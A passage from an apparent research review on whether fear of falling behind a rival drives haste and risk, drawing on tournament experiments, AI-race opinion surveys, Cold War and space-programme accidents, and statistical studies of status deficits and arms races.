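In this version of the model, Unsafe play almost disappears at high risk, but real players at a 90 percent maximum risk still chose it more than half the time. The version that fits the data best contains far more noise. In that version, someone comparing two strategies whose earnings differ by 50 units switches to the better one only about 62 percent of the time. None of the four strategies depends on who is ahead, so the model can show how copying might keep unsafe behaviour going, but it does not test whether being behind causes it.

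### Rank and risk among professionals

Weightlifting offers better evidence on the effects of position, because the same athlete often moves up and down the ranking during one competition. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) uses 41,550 observations from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters have six attempts and announce each weight in advance. A heavier weight scores more but is more likely to end in failure, so the announced weight measures how much risk the athlete is willing to take.

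Athletes took the least risk when they were in first place. The weights they announced rose steadily from first to sixth place and then fell, and from about seventeenth place down they were no different from the leader's. In the simpler estimates, an athlete in sixth place announced 0.9 kg more than the same athlete would in first place. In estimates that correct for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, the difference was at least 1.8 kg, which is half the average increase between attempts.

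This pattern resembles Stafford and colleagues' model, where the danger comes from a competitor who is behind but could still win. Prizes also seem to affect risk-taking, since the two largest jumps in risk between neighbouring places were from first to second and from third, the last place that earns a medal, to fourth. In an experiment reported in *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016), participants also took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win. If AI companies behave similarly, a company that expects several firms to prosper should take less risk than one that expects a single winner, even if both are equally far behind.

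Genakos and Pagliero also found that leaders performed worse. An athlete was at least 10 percent more likely to lift a given weight when in sixth place than when in first. Pressure is the most likely explanation, since athletes also failed more often in more intense or prestigious competitions. A leader could therefore choose cautiously and still make more mistakes.

The study has two advantages over games between strangers. The athletes were professionals competing for medals, money and sometimes jobs, and coaches typically chose the weights, so the pattern does not depend only on the lifter's emotions. The study shows that trailing competitors will gamble with their own results, but because a failed lift harms no one else, it does not show whether they would gamble with other people's safety.

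Whether playing safe protects a lead may also depend on the kind of gamble the rival takes. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, had pairs of people choose between a safe and a risky strategy, sometimes with one of them starting ahead. They found that risk-taking depended on the size of the lead and on the *correlation* between the two gambles, meaning how far they tended to succeed or fail together. A leader who copies a trailing rival's gamble is sure to stay ahead if both gambles always have the same outcome, but can lose if the outcomes are independent. AI companies that use similar methods may be closer to the first case, which would give a leader a reason to match a trailing rival's risks.

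### Whether people who are behind work harder

Experiments on *patent races* give little support to the idea that being behind makes people work faster, which is different from taking more risks. In these races, competitors invest in research over several stages, and the first to reach a target wins.

Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested a well-known theoretical model of patent races. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way the model predicted. Tied competitors invested more as they approached the end, but participants in general invested more the further they had progressed, so the tie may not have been the reason.

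In a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers the least. Players who started as followers were also less likely to win. These results suggest that a close race speeds up development more than a clear lag does, and that a laggard may slow down rather than speed up.

Leaks between competitors sped up research in this experiment, although complete and immediate sharing slows the race in Gan's model. Players who gained from a rival's knowledge in one round invested more in the next, perhaps because what they learned made their own research more productive.

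### From paid strangers to companies and states

Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's game had no history with each other and no national pride at stake, yet more than half of their choices were Unsafe. Hostility is evidently not necessary for people to take such risks. But the experiment does not show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and Unsafe paid more in every round anyway. Measuring the effect of competition would require a comparison group playing alone.

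It is hard to know whether a company would take more or less risk than the participants did. The pressure from regulators, courts and customers that Askell and colleagues describe could make it more careful than someone playing for a £2 prize in a 20-minute study. The number of people involved in each decision could also make it more careful. But the participants risked only their own earnings, and a company might take chances with other people's safety that its managers would not take with their own money. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game leaves out risks to others, which are central to most of the formal models.

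The participants could see the exact positions on their screens, and the weightlifters could follow the results on a public board, so both were responding to a real gap whose size they knew. But companies and governments have to guess how far a rival has got, and none of these studies shows what people do when they wrongly believe that they are behind.

None of the studies set out to make participants feel wronged, either. An experimenter could do this by giving one player a head start, then telling half of the trailing players that the leader had earned it and the other half that the leader had cheated.

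### Telling people that a rival is ahead

Surveys can vary beliefs directly by giving randomly chosen groups different information about a rival. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in January 2019, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) told American respondents that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some respondents then read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, while others read one warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

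The article about staying ahead barely changed respondents' opinions. Fear of China may still have an effect, since even the respondents who read no article had already heard that an arms race was beginning. The warning about war reduced support for more investment in military AI by 27 percent. That effect may be fragile, because a third article describing the same risk of war changed opinions little. It quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, whereas the warning quoted Elon Musk.

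News about what other countries are doing has had clearer effects on support for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, a survey of 2,500 Americans, people became more supportive of these weapons when they learned that other countries were already developing them. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found a similar effect. In a lecture covered by The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he said that people's moral qualms went away when they heard that adversaries already had the technology.

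Fear of a rival may not be the whole explanation, because in *AI on the Battlefield?* support also rose when the countries developing the weapons were allies. Some respondents may have concluded that a weapon was more acceptable, or simply inevitable, once others were building it. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China in which respondents were about as willing to use autonomous weapons against a terrorist group as against an aggressive state. That experiment varied who the opponent was but not whether it was ahead, so it bears only indirectly on perceived lag.

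Many Americans think the United States is behind in AI. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, reported in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 36 percent said China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Ordinary polls like this one cannot show cause and effect.

The groups more likely to think the United States was behind were less likely to think it important for the country to lead. Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, 43 percent thought China was ahead, compared with 30 percent on the Republican side. Only 34 percent of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 54 percent of Republicans. The same pattern appears between women and men. Party loyalty and other differences could explain this, but it suggests that people can believe their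 country is behind without wanting it to race.

Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the policy research organisation RAND, asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10, and 72 percent gave it at least 6. RAND took this as strong agreement with the White House's aim of global dominance, but the question did not ask what people would give up for US leadership.

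Polls that offer a choice between speed and safety produce different results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter AI rules even if this might give China the lead. In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters had supported both stricter rules and keeping the American lead. In a June 2024 poll reported by TIME, 50 percent of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to enforce safety limits, and 23 percent wanted it to build as fast as possible to outpace China.

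These answers are a poor guide to what officials would do. A voter who accepts losing the lead in a survey faces no consequences for saying so, while an official might take the blame if it happened. Forced-choice questions also make people choose between speed and safety, which many do not see as opposites. In GovAI's survey, support for military AI investment was almost unrelated to support for cooperation with China. A more direct test would be to tell a random half of a group of officials that China had taken the lead in AI, and then ask all of them how much testing a new model should undergo before release.

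## Historical cases of feared technological gaps

In the 1950s, American officials greatly overestimated how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had. With later counts, we can examine what the mistake sped up, how it affected safety, and whether anyone slowed down once the truth came out. The same questions apply to the American atomic bomb project, which began partly out of fear that Germany would build one first. In Soviet rocketry, the lag was often real, but the accidents give more direct evidence about safety.

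### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA collection *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the missile gap to an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American attachés at a Moscow air show counted 28 Bison bombers, a type that seemed able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many. It also made assumptions about the factory's floor space and labour shifts, and about a second factory that did not exist. The official estimate in 1956 was that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. American studies had concluded that the Soviets would need about that many to destroy their likely targets, so the figure also matched what analysts thought Moscow wanted.

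Economists at the CIA found the error by studying the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five rather than ten, so its output was about half the estimate. In the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that the Soviets had fooled the attachés by flying the same planes past them repeatedly. Kaplan's 1983 chapter describes this as an unconfirmed theory.

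The correction might have led analysts to doubt their view of Soviet aims, but two events in 1957 seemed to support it. In August the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Analysts decided that the Soviets had chosen to build missiles instead of bombers. That November, the official estimate predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if Moscow rushed. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially replaced the word "bombers" with "ICBMs" and kept the number.

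The Gaither report added to the alarm in the same month. President Eisenhower had appointed the panel that wrote it because he wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The report was secret, but the press was soon discussing its warning that within a few years a Soviet surprise attack might disarm the United States.

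### Why the missile estimates stayed high

The following table gives successive forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have deployed by mid-1963. The first three rows come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, and the last from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force view |
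| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 |

The later count was 91. The errors were worse for nearer dates. In February 1960, most agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but the true number was 4.

An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile test flights by July 1959, but there had been only 15 when it met that August. It concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. But because the tests continued, analysts assumed that the Soviets meant to deploy the missile widely. In fact, the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design.

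Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA branch that studied missiles, used American experience to work out what a large Soviet programme would look like. Deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and the CIA could find no sign of them. In early 1960, a group from several agencies examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. The Air Force instead took the lack of evidence to mean that American intelligence was missing the missiles. Officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, suggested that the Soviets had hidden them in barn silos and monasteries, a claim that no unsuccessful search could disprove.

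The missile gap also rested on a misleading comparison. The Arms Control Association points out that until January 1960, American estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviets could build, and critics compared it with the number the United States planned to build. This made the United States look behind, although it never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. When the Defense Department switched to estimating what the Soviets would probably build, senators demanded to know why it had changed the measure.

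### Who gained from the missile gap

Estimates of large Soviet forces gave the Air Force an argument for a bigger budget. Its allies also had their own interests. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for Convair, which made the Atlas missile, and Symington was preparing to run for president. John F. Kennedy, who beat Symington for the Democratic nomination, told the Senate that the country faced "a gap on which we are gambling with our survival", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

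The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained from the belief because it hid his weakness. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. But the bluff encouraged the United States to build more missiles, which made his position worse.

An agency can stand to gain from an estimate and still be right. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and benefited from making the Soviet threat look small, so other agencies discounted their low figures. Those figures turned out to be the closest, including a June 1961 estimate that put the current Soviet force at "a few".

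It is also unclear how cynical Kennedy was, since he may have exploited a fear that he shared. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the idea that the intelligence agencies kept him uninformed, because the CIA's director briefed him on Soviet missiles during the campaign. But the briefing is unlikely to have told him that the gap was imaginary, since the CIA itself still expected hundreds of Soviet missiles. The August 1960 estimate, in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, warned that even the number of missiles the CIA projected would let the Soviets severely damage most American bomber bases by late 1961.

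### A build-up that outlived its reason

Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Those successes also led the Air Force to protect its existing bombers from a surprise attack by spreading them among more bases and keeping some in the air. Kaplan notes that the Air Force resisted a proposal to build hardened shelters for the bombers. The official objection was cost, but he thinks the real one was that shelters would have weakened the case for more bombers.

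Keeping armed bombers in the air reduced safety. In January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, neither of which produced a nuclear explosion. Other nuclear-armed B-52s crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, years after the missile gap had disappeared. The Air Force took more care with the first three Minuteman missiles, which became operational during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Safety precautions required about eight hours of preparation before launch, but the Air Force could waive them in an emergency.

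By then, American leaders had known for about a year that they were ahead. Corona, the first American spy satellite, had begun returning photographs in August 1960, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, had called the missile gap a hoax in spring 1961. In September 1961 the official estimate of Soviet missile launchers fell to between 10 and 25, and only the Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

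The United States still built 1,000 Minutemen, although Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, restrained the military somewhat. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended aircraft and missiles costing about $3.1 billion less than the Air Force and Navy wanted. Another government analysis, published by the Office of the Historian, found that going from 950 Minutemen to 1,200 was worthwhile but going further was not. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked why the country needed so many when the Soviets had so few, and the answer was political, because nobody wanted to be blamed if a later Soviet programme put the United States behind.

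There was another serious argument for the missiles, although continuing the build-up after the gap had disappeared looks like rationalization. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had argued that the United States needed forces that could survive a surprise attack, whichever side had more missiles. Kaplan replies that this argument also relied on the inflated estimates, because a small Soviet force could not have threatened American bases. Learning that the gap didn't exist seems to have reduced the build-up slightly without removing the pressure behind it. Lyndon Johnson, who had led the Senate's questioning about the gap, said as president in 1967 that satellites had shown the country had been building things it didn't need.

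Correcting the mistake also created a danger. In October 1961, the deputy defense secretary announced publicly that the United States was ahead. Naftali argues that Khrushchev, unable to bluff any longer, tried to frighten the Americans by pressuring them around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis. If he is right, the episode fits the spiral model. Naftali thinks a private message might have been wiser, but he admits that nobody can know how best to tell a rival that its bluff has failed.

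### The German atomic bomb

Allied scientists had better grounds for fearing a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and The New York Review of Books mentions evidence of German work with heavy water, a material used in some reactors. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States would have any. He had no intelligence reports to support this, but assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. Compton also ran a laboratory in the American project and wanted it to move faster, so the warning helped his case. That summer, the project turned from research to production.

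Germany made the opposite choice at about the same time. Its officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort to finish during the war, and that nobody else was likely to build one either. According to Bernstein and Cassidy, German scientists still believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. So the side that was ahead raced against a rival that didn't know it was behind. Complacency may have slowed the Germans, but the effort a bomb required might have stopped them anyway.

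American leaders were slow to stop fearing a German atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was not serious. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not rely on this while contrary signs remained unexplained. Samuel Goudsmit reached the same conclusion in November 1944. He was the scientific head of Alsos, an Allied mission that followed the advancing armies and seized German laboratories and papers. According to Time magazine, Goudsmit later told the Senate that German physicists had thought atomic bombs were "a hundred years away".

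Work on the American bomb did not slow down. The CERN Courier describes a race against the clock at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapon, and says few people there questioned whether to continue. By then the project had other purposes. Makhijani notes that an early discussion of targets named the Japanese fleet at Truk, while plans for using the bomb against Germany remained vague.

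Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, asked to leave the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In the *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could not have been close. Inlow later made the same kind of inference about Soviet missiles, using the difficulty of one's own work to judge a rival's.

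Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common, he says, was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this about forty years later, so it is better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each one was. Security officers had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues lost a chance to hear the case for stopping.

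The effect on safety is hard to judge. In 1942, when fear of Germany was at its height, physicists still took the time to calculate whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it almost certainly could not. The two best-known fatal accidents at Los Alamos, in which physicists set off a chain reaction in a plutonium core, occurred in August 1945 and May 1946, after Japan had announced its surrender. A race with an enemy therefore cannot have been the immediate cause, although wartime habits may have contributed. If safety practice includes delay, the more important failure was that the project's leaders never paused to reconsider the project when the German threat disappeared.

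### Rocket accidents

In 1960 the Soviet Union really was behind in usable ICBMs. Its only ICBM needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and crews could not leave it fueled for long. Khrushchev had begun cutting conventional forces and relying on future missiles, so he badly needed the missile's replacement, the R-16.

Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the new missile forces, wanted the R-16 to fly before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on November 7. After crews fuelled the first missile in October, they found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the missile and take it off the pad, which would probably have delayed the launch by weeks. Instead, engineers repaired it fully fuelled, with many more people nearby than the work required. On October 24 a control error started the second-stage engine, which set fire to the fuel below it. The fire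 killed at least 74 people, including Nedelin, who had been sitting close to the rocket.

Moscow announced that Nedelin had died in an air crash, and did not admit the truth until 1989. Parkinson and Potter describe how American analysts worked out what had happened from an unusual number of flights to the test range and a three-month halt in launches. The R-16 flew in February 1961, so the attempt to save a few weeks may have caused a longer delay.

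The Soviet space programme took a similar risk in April 1967. It had launched no cosmonauts since March 1965, while the United States had flown ten Gemini crews. Three uncrewed launch attempts with the new Soyuz spacecraft in the previous five months had all gone badly. One spacecraft went out of control and destroyed itself, one caused a fatal fire on the launch pad, and the third returned with a hole burned through its heat shield. Managers skipped the obvious next step, a successful uncrewed flight, and launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, planning to dock it with a second crewed ship. After a solar panel failed to open, controllers cancelled the second launch and called Komarov back. His main parachute stuck in its container, the reserve parachute tangled, and he died on impact.

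Soviet leaders wanted a success in the revolution's fiftieth anniversary year, but the evidence that they ordered the launch despite known dangers is mixed. In a popular story, engineers had listed 203 faults and the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin tried to have the flight postponed. The story depends heavily on the recollections of one former KGB officer, and historians doubt much of it. The decision to fly a crew after three failures is better established and is enough to show a lapse in safety.

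On January 27, 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at high pressure, left a lot of flammable material inside, and fitted a hatch that the crew could not open quickly. It had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. NASA was working to land astronauts on the Moon before the end of the decade, a deadline Kennedy had set in 1961, weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

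The Apollo 1 fire had causes besides hurry. Pure oxygen saved weight, and NASA had used it on every earlier crewed flight without a fire, so engineers had grown used to the danger. Pressure to launch can also arise without a foreign rival. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who wanted to wait for warmer weather, at a time when NASA was struggling to keep to its own flight schedule. A rival may matter mainly because it leads officials to set a deadline. That deadline can outlast the lag, as it did in the United States, which had largely caught up by 1967.

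Rivalry also kept the United States and the Soviet Union from sharing safety lessons. In 1961 a Soviet cosmonaut trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and Moscow kept the accident secret for 25 years. News of it might have made NASA more careful, though American engineers already knew of fires in their own chambers.

The American programme stopped flying crews for about 20 months after its 1967 accident, and the Soviet programme stopped for about 18 months after its own accident that year. NASA redesigned the hatch, replaced flammable materials and reached the Moon in July 1969, so in that race, at least, the leader kept its lead despite a long delay for safety.

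### Reasonable fears and useful investments

Bird and Bird call the missile estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The Soviets had tested an ICBM first, they hid their factories, and Khrushchev claimed that mass production had begun. They also had a large force of shorter-range missiles, which the estimate that ended belief in the missile gap put at 250 to 300 launchers, most of them within range of Europe. An American ally could therefore have been right to fear Soviet missiles in 1961.

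Wohlstetter (1974) argues that, over a much longer period than the missile gap, the United States systematically underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. He thought the fame of the missile gap had created a myth that American intelligence constantly exaggerated Soviet forces. A government that learned from the missile gap to discount every warning would have underestimated Soviet deployments a few years later.

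Fear of a lag can also lead governments to fund things that do no obvious harm. In reaction to Sputnik, the United States introduced new science and engineering programmes and financial aid for students, and Congress created NASA in 1958. Eisenhower approved the Corona satellite four months after Sputnik. Its first fully successful mission produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights over the country. Planning for such satellites had begun earlier, but spending money to measure the gap finally showed that it did not exist.

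### How far the cases apply to AI

Historians remember these cases because the fears were badly wrong or because people died. They write less about feared gaps that proved real or that faded without any change in policy. Three cases are too few to establish how often a perceived lag leads to haste, or how often haste leads to an accident. They also lack a comparison group. The United States would have built many missiles without fearing a missile gap, and rockets exploded in the 1950s even when nobody was rushing.

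Governments ordered the bombs and rockets and could have cancelled them, while private companies build most advanced AI and answer to investors and customers as well as officials. That may make an AI company quicker to abandon a project that stops making money, but it also means the company has more rivals. Most of the people who died in the rocket accidents worked on the programme or flew in it, whereas an AI accident could harm many outsiders.

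Progress in AI is also easier to see than Soviet missile progress was in some ways, and harder in others. Anyone can test a rival's model on the day of its release, whereas no American analyst in 1960 had seen a Soviet ICBM. But launch sites are large and fixed, so analysts could eventually count them in satellite photographs. An AI laboratory can keep its best model to itself for months, and satellite photographs of its data centres show roughly how much computing power it has, but not how well it uses it.

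## Statistical studies of status grievances, arms races and war

Political scientists have looked beyond a few famous cases and compared hundreds of disputes between states, most of which never became wars. Some ask whether states that feel denied recognition start more conflicts, and others ask whether states that arm against each other are more likely to fight.

### Measuring a lack of status

*Status Deficits and War* (Renshon, 2016) inferred each state's status from the diplomats that other states sent to it. Earlier researchers had counted the diplomats, but Renshon used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, so that a diplomat from a well-connected state counts for more than one from an isolated state. He also used an algorithm to sort states into closely connected communities, because states mostly compare themselves with their peers. Mongolia, for example, is unlikely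 to compete for status with the United Kingdom.

A state's *status deficit* is its rank in material power minus its rank in status. It is the closest measure of grievance in these data, assuming that a powerful state thinks it deserves high status. The invented example below has a community of eight states, where rank 8 is the highest.

| Situation | Power rank | Status rank | Deficit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
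| Starting point | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| The state expands its army | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A prominent neighbour withdraws its diplomats | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The deficit rises to 3 whether the state grows stronger or a neighbour snubs it, so a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether anyone has wronged the state.

Renshon found that states with larger status deficits were significantly more likely to start wars and *militarized disputes*, in which states threaten, display or use force. An earlier version of the research, Renshon's *Fighting for Status* (2012), found this at almost every level of conflict intensity. Starting a conflict also seemed to raise a state's status over the next five and ten years, and winning added only moderately to the gain.

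### Insult or growing power

The main objection to these results is that a state with a status deficit is often also a rising power. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23* (Levy, Barnhart and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Renshon's later book, Robert Trager points out that the statistics do not separate the effects of the two. Rising states might start conflicts because they can now win them, whether or not they feel slighted. China's complaints about American chip controls present the same problem, since China's technical strength has grown along with its grievances.

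The association also varies with the period and the power of the state. Trager notes that it is absent before the First World War, when historians usually think states cared most about status, and robust afterwards. Another reviewer, Kathleen Powers, notes that deficits within a community had no apparent effect on whether major powers started disputes. Renshon agreed that the link is stronger for small states and said this fits a laboratory experiment in which threats to status had less effect on people who felt powerful. The evidence is therefore weakest for major powers, the kind of state that leads in AI.

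Some of the underlying rankings look wrong. For 1817 the method ranks Bavaria first in the world and England fifth, two years after a peace congress at which England had great influence and Bavaria hardly took part. The method also places each state in only one community, and it treats Prussia as a competitor of the small German states, although Prussia wanted to join the great powers. Renshon accepts that the algorithm misses states with such ambitions. Trager thinks fixing these errors might strengthen the results, since random mistakes in a measure usually hide a real association.

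Earlier studies of the same idea, which Renshon reviews in the *Introduction* (2017) to the book, contradicted each other. One study of all states from 1946 to 1965 found less conflict in years when the mismatch between power and status was greater. Another, covering 1950 to 1964, found more conflict in such years. The periods are almost the same, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers measured status or conflict. Researchers still differ on how to measure status. Yu (2025), in *Remeasuring Status*, counts material capability as part of a state's status, whereas Renshon compares status with capability to find the deficit.

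### Anger or calculation

If a lack of status does cause conflict, it may do so through calculation, anger or both. Renshon's *Introduction* argues that states fight to change what others believe about them. War suits this purpose because it is public, dramatic and hard to misread. But in the 2012 research's experiment with political and military leaders, negative emotions were a key reason why concern about status impaired their judgement. Both explanations could be true, and they suggest different remedies. A calculating state might accept another route to recognition, while an angry one might refuse it. One possible route is joining international organisations. Renshon found that states also gained status this way, particularly between 1961 and 2001.

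Leaders' statements do not settle whether concern for status drove their decisions. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would have to "take second place among the Powers". Renshon reads the crisis as mostly about status. The political scientist Jack Levy, who introduced the roundtable, thinks Russian leaders feared that a concession would make them look weak and shift the balance of power against them. In his report to the tsar the next day, Sazonov wrote little about status and a good deal about that balance. Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) distinguish status from reputation, a belief about how a party tends to behave, but a politician who mentions prestige may mean either.

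Levy also doubts that Germany, one of Renshon's main cases, was willing to fight for status. Germany built a large navy partly to make Britain treat it as an equal. In 1911 and 1912, it gave up the naval race because it could not mount a serious challenge at sea, and moved money back to the army. Relations with Britain improved for a time. The laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model similarly gives up when it is hopelessly behind. But giving up the naval race did not keep Germany from going to war in 1914.

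### Counting arms races

Findings on whether arms races lead to war can depend heavily on how an arms race is defined. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 disputes and calculated how fast each side's military had been growing beforehand. He multiplied the two growth rates and called a high result an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

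Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the choice of cases. The index multiplies two states' growth rates in military spending to identify pairs in which both are arming, but it doesn't always do so. In a hypothetical example, a pair scores 100 if both states raise spending by 10 percent, but also if one raises it by 50 percent and the other by 2 percent, which is closer to a build-up by one side than to a race.

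The world wars caused a bigger problem. Wallace split them into pairs of opponents and counted each pair as a separate war, so a war between two alliances of three states could count as nine wars. His pairs included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was already under way.

When Diehl recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, the link between arms races and war nearly disappeared. In 1997 the political scientist Susan Sample tested different combinations of arms-race measures and dispute lists. The table includes her result for Diehl's measure applied to a larger set of disputes.

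| Study | Wars after an arms race | Wars without an arms race | Ratio of the two rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

Diehl found no statistically significant link between arms races and war, but this is only weak evidence that arms races are harmless. The sample included only 13 arms races, so the true rate of war after an arms race could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 54 percent. Adding a single world war, counted as nine pairs of opposing states that were all in arms races, would raise the observed rate from 23 to 55 percent.

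Sample found a significant link between arms races and war, and it stayed positive with every measure and list she tried, even after she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars. A newer data set of 2,324 confrontations between rival states gives similar figures, although its measure of military build-ups is provisional. War followed 21 percent of the confrontations in which both sides had already built up their forces and 8 percent of the rest. So disputes that follow an arms race are probably two or three times as likely as other disputes to become wars, but about three quarters of those that follow an arms race do not.

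### Whether arms races cause wars

These percentages cover only disputes that began. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) points out that such data cannot test deterrence, the idea that a strong military discourages attack. If an arms race frightens both sides into avoiding a dispute, the data do not include that case.

Some invented numbers show how misleading this could be:

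| | 100 pairs in an arms race | 100 pairs not in one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that have a dispute | 20 | 60 |
| Pairs that go to war | 5 | 6 |
| Wars as a share of disputes | 25% | 10% |
| Wars as a share of all pairs | 5% | 6% |

In this example, arms races slightly reduce the danger, but looking only at disputes would make them seem to more than double it. Gibler and colleagues therefore studied arms races during periods of rivalry.

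Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied to Sample that researchers still had to find out whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might cause war directly, for instance by giving one side a reason to strike first. It might cause war indirectly, by strengthening hardliners who later reject a compromise. The link would be spurious if, for example, two states armed and fought because both claimed the same territory, in which case stopping the arms race would not prevent the war.

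The last possibility has some support. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* reports that states are most likely to race when they are competing over something important. Important stakes also give states a reason to fight, so a study that ignores them will exaggerate the effect of the race itself.

Motives are even harder to measure than stakes. Nioutsikos, writing about Greece and Turkey, argues that motives turn two military build-ups into an arms race, and that research on the two countries has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to measure. Spending figures show that both countries bought weapons, but not whether either did so because of the other. The same is true of two AI companies that increase their spending on computing power, since each might have done so without a rival.

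### Fighting before falling behind

A state with no grievance can also start a war because it expects to be weaker later. This *preventive motive* is the part of this research closest to perceived lag. Jervis describes an example, Japan's attack on Russia in 1904.

Suppose two states will soon divide a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. One state is declining, so its chance of winning a war is 70 percent today but only 40 percent later.

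- If it fights now, it can expect 70 − 10 = 60.
- If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war. The rival will therefore insist on at least 50, which leaves the declining state with 50 at most.

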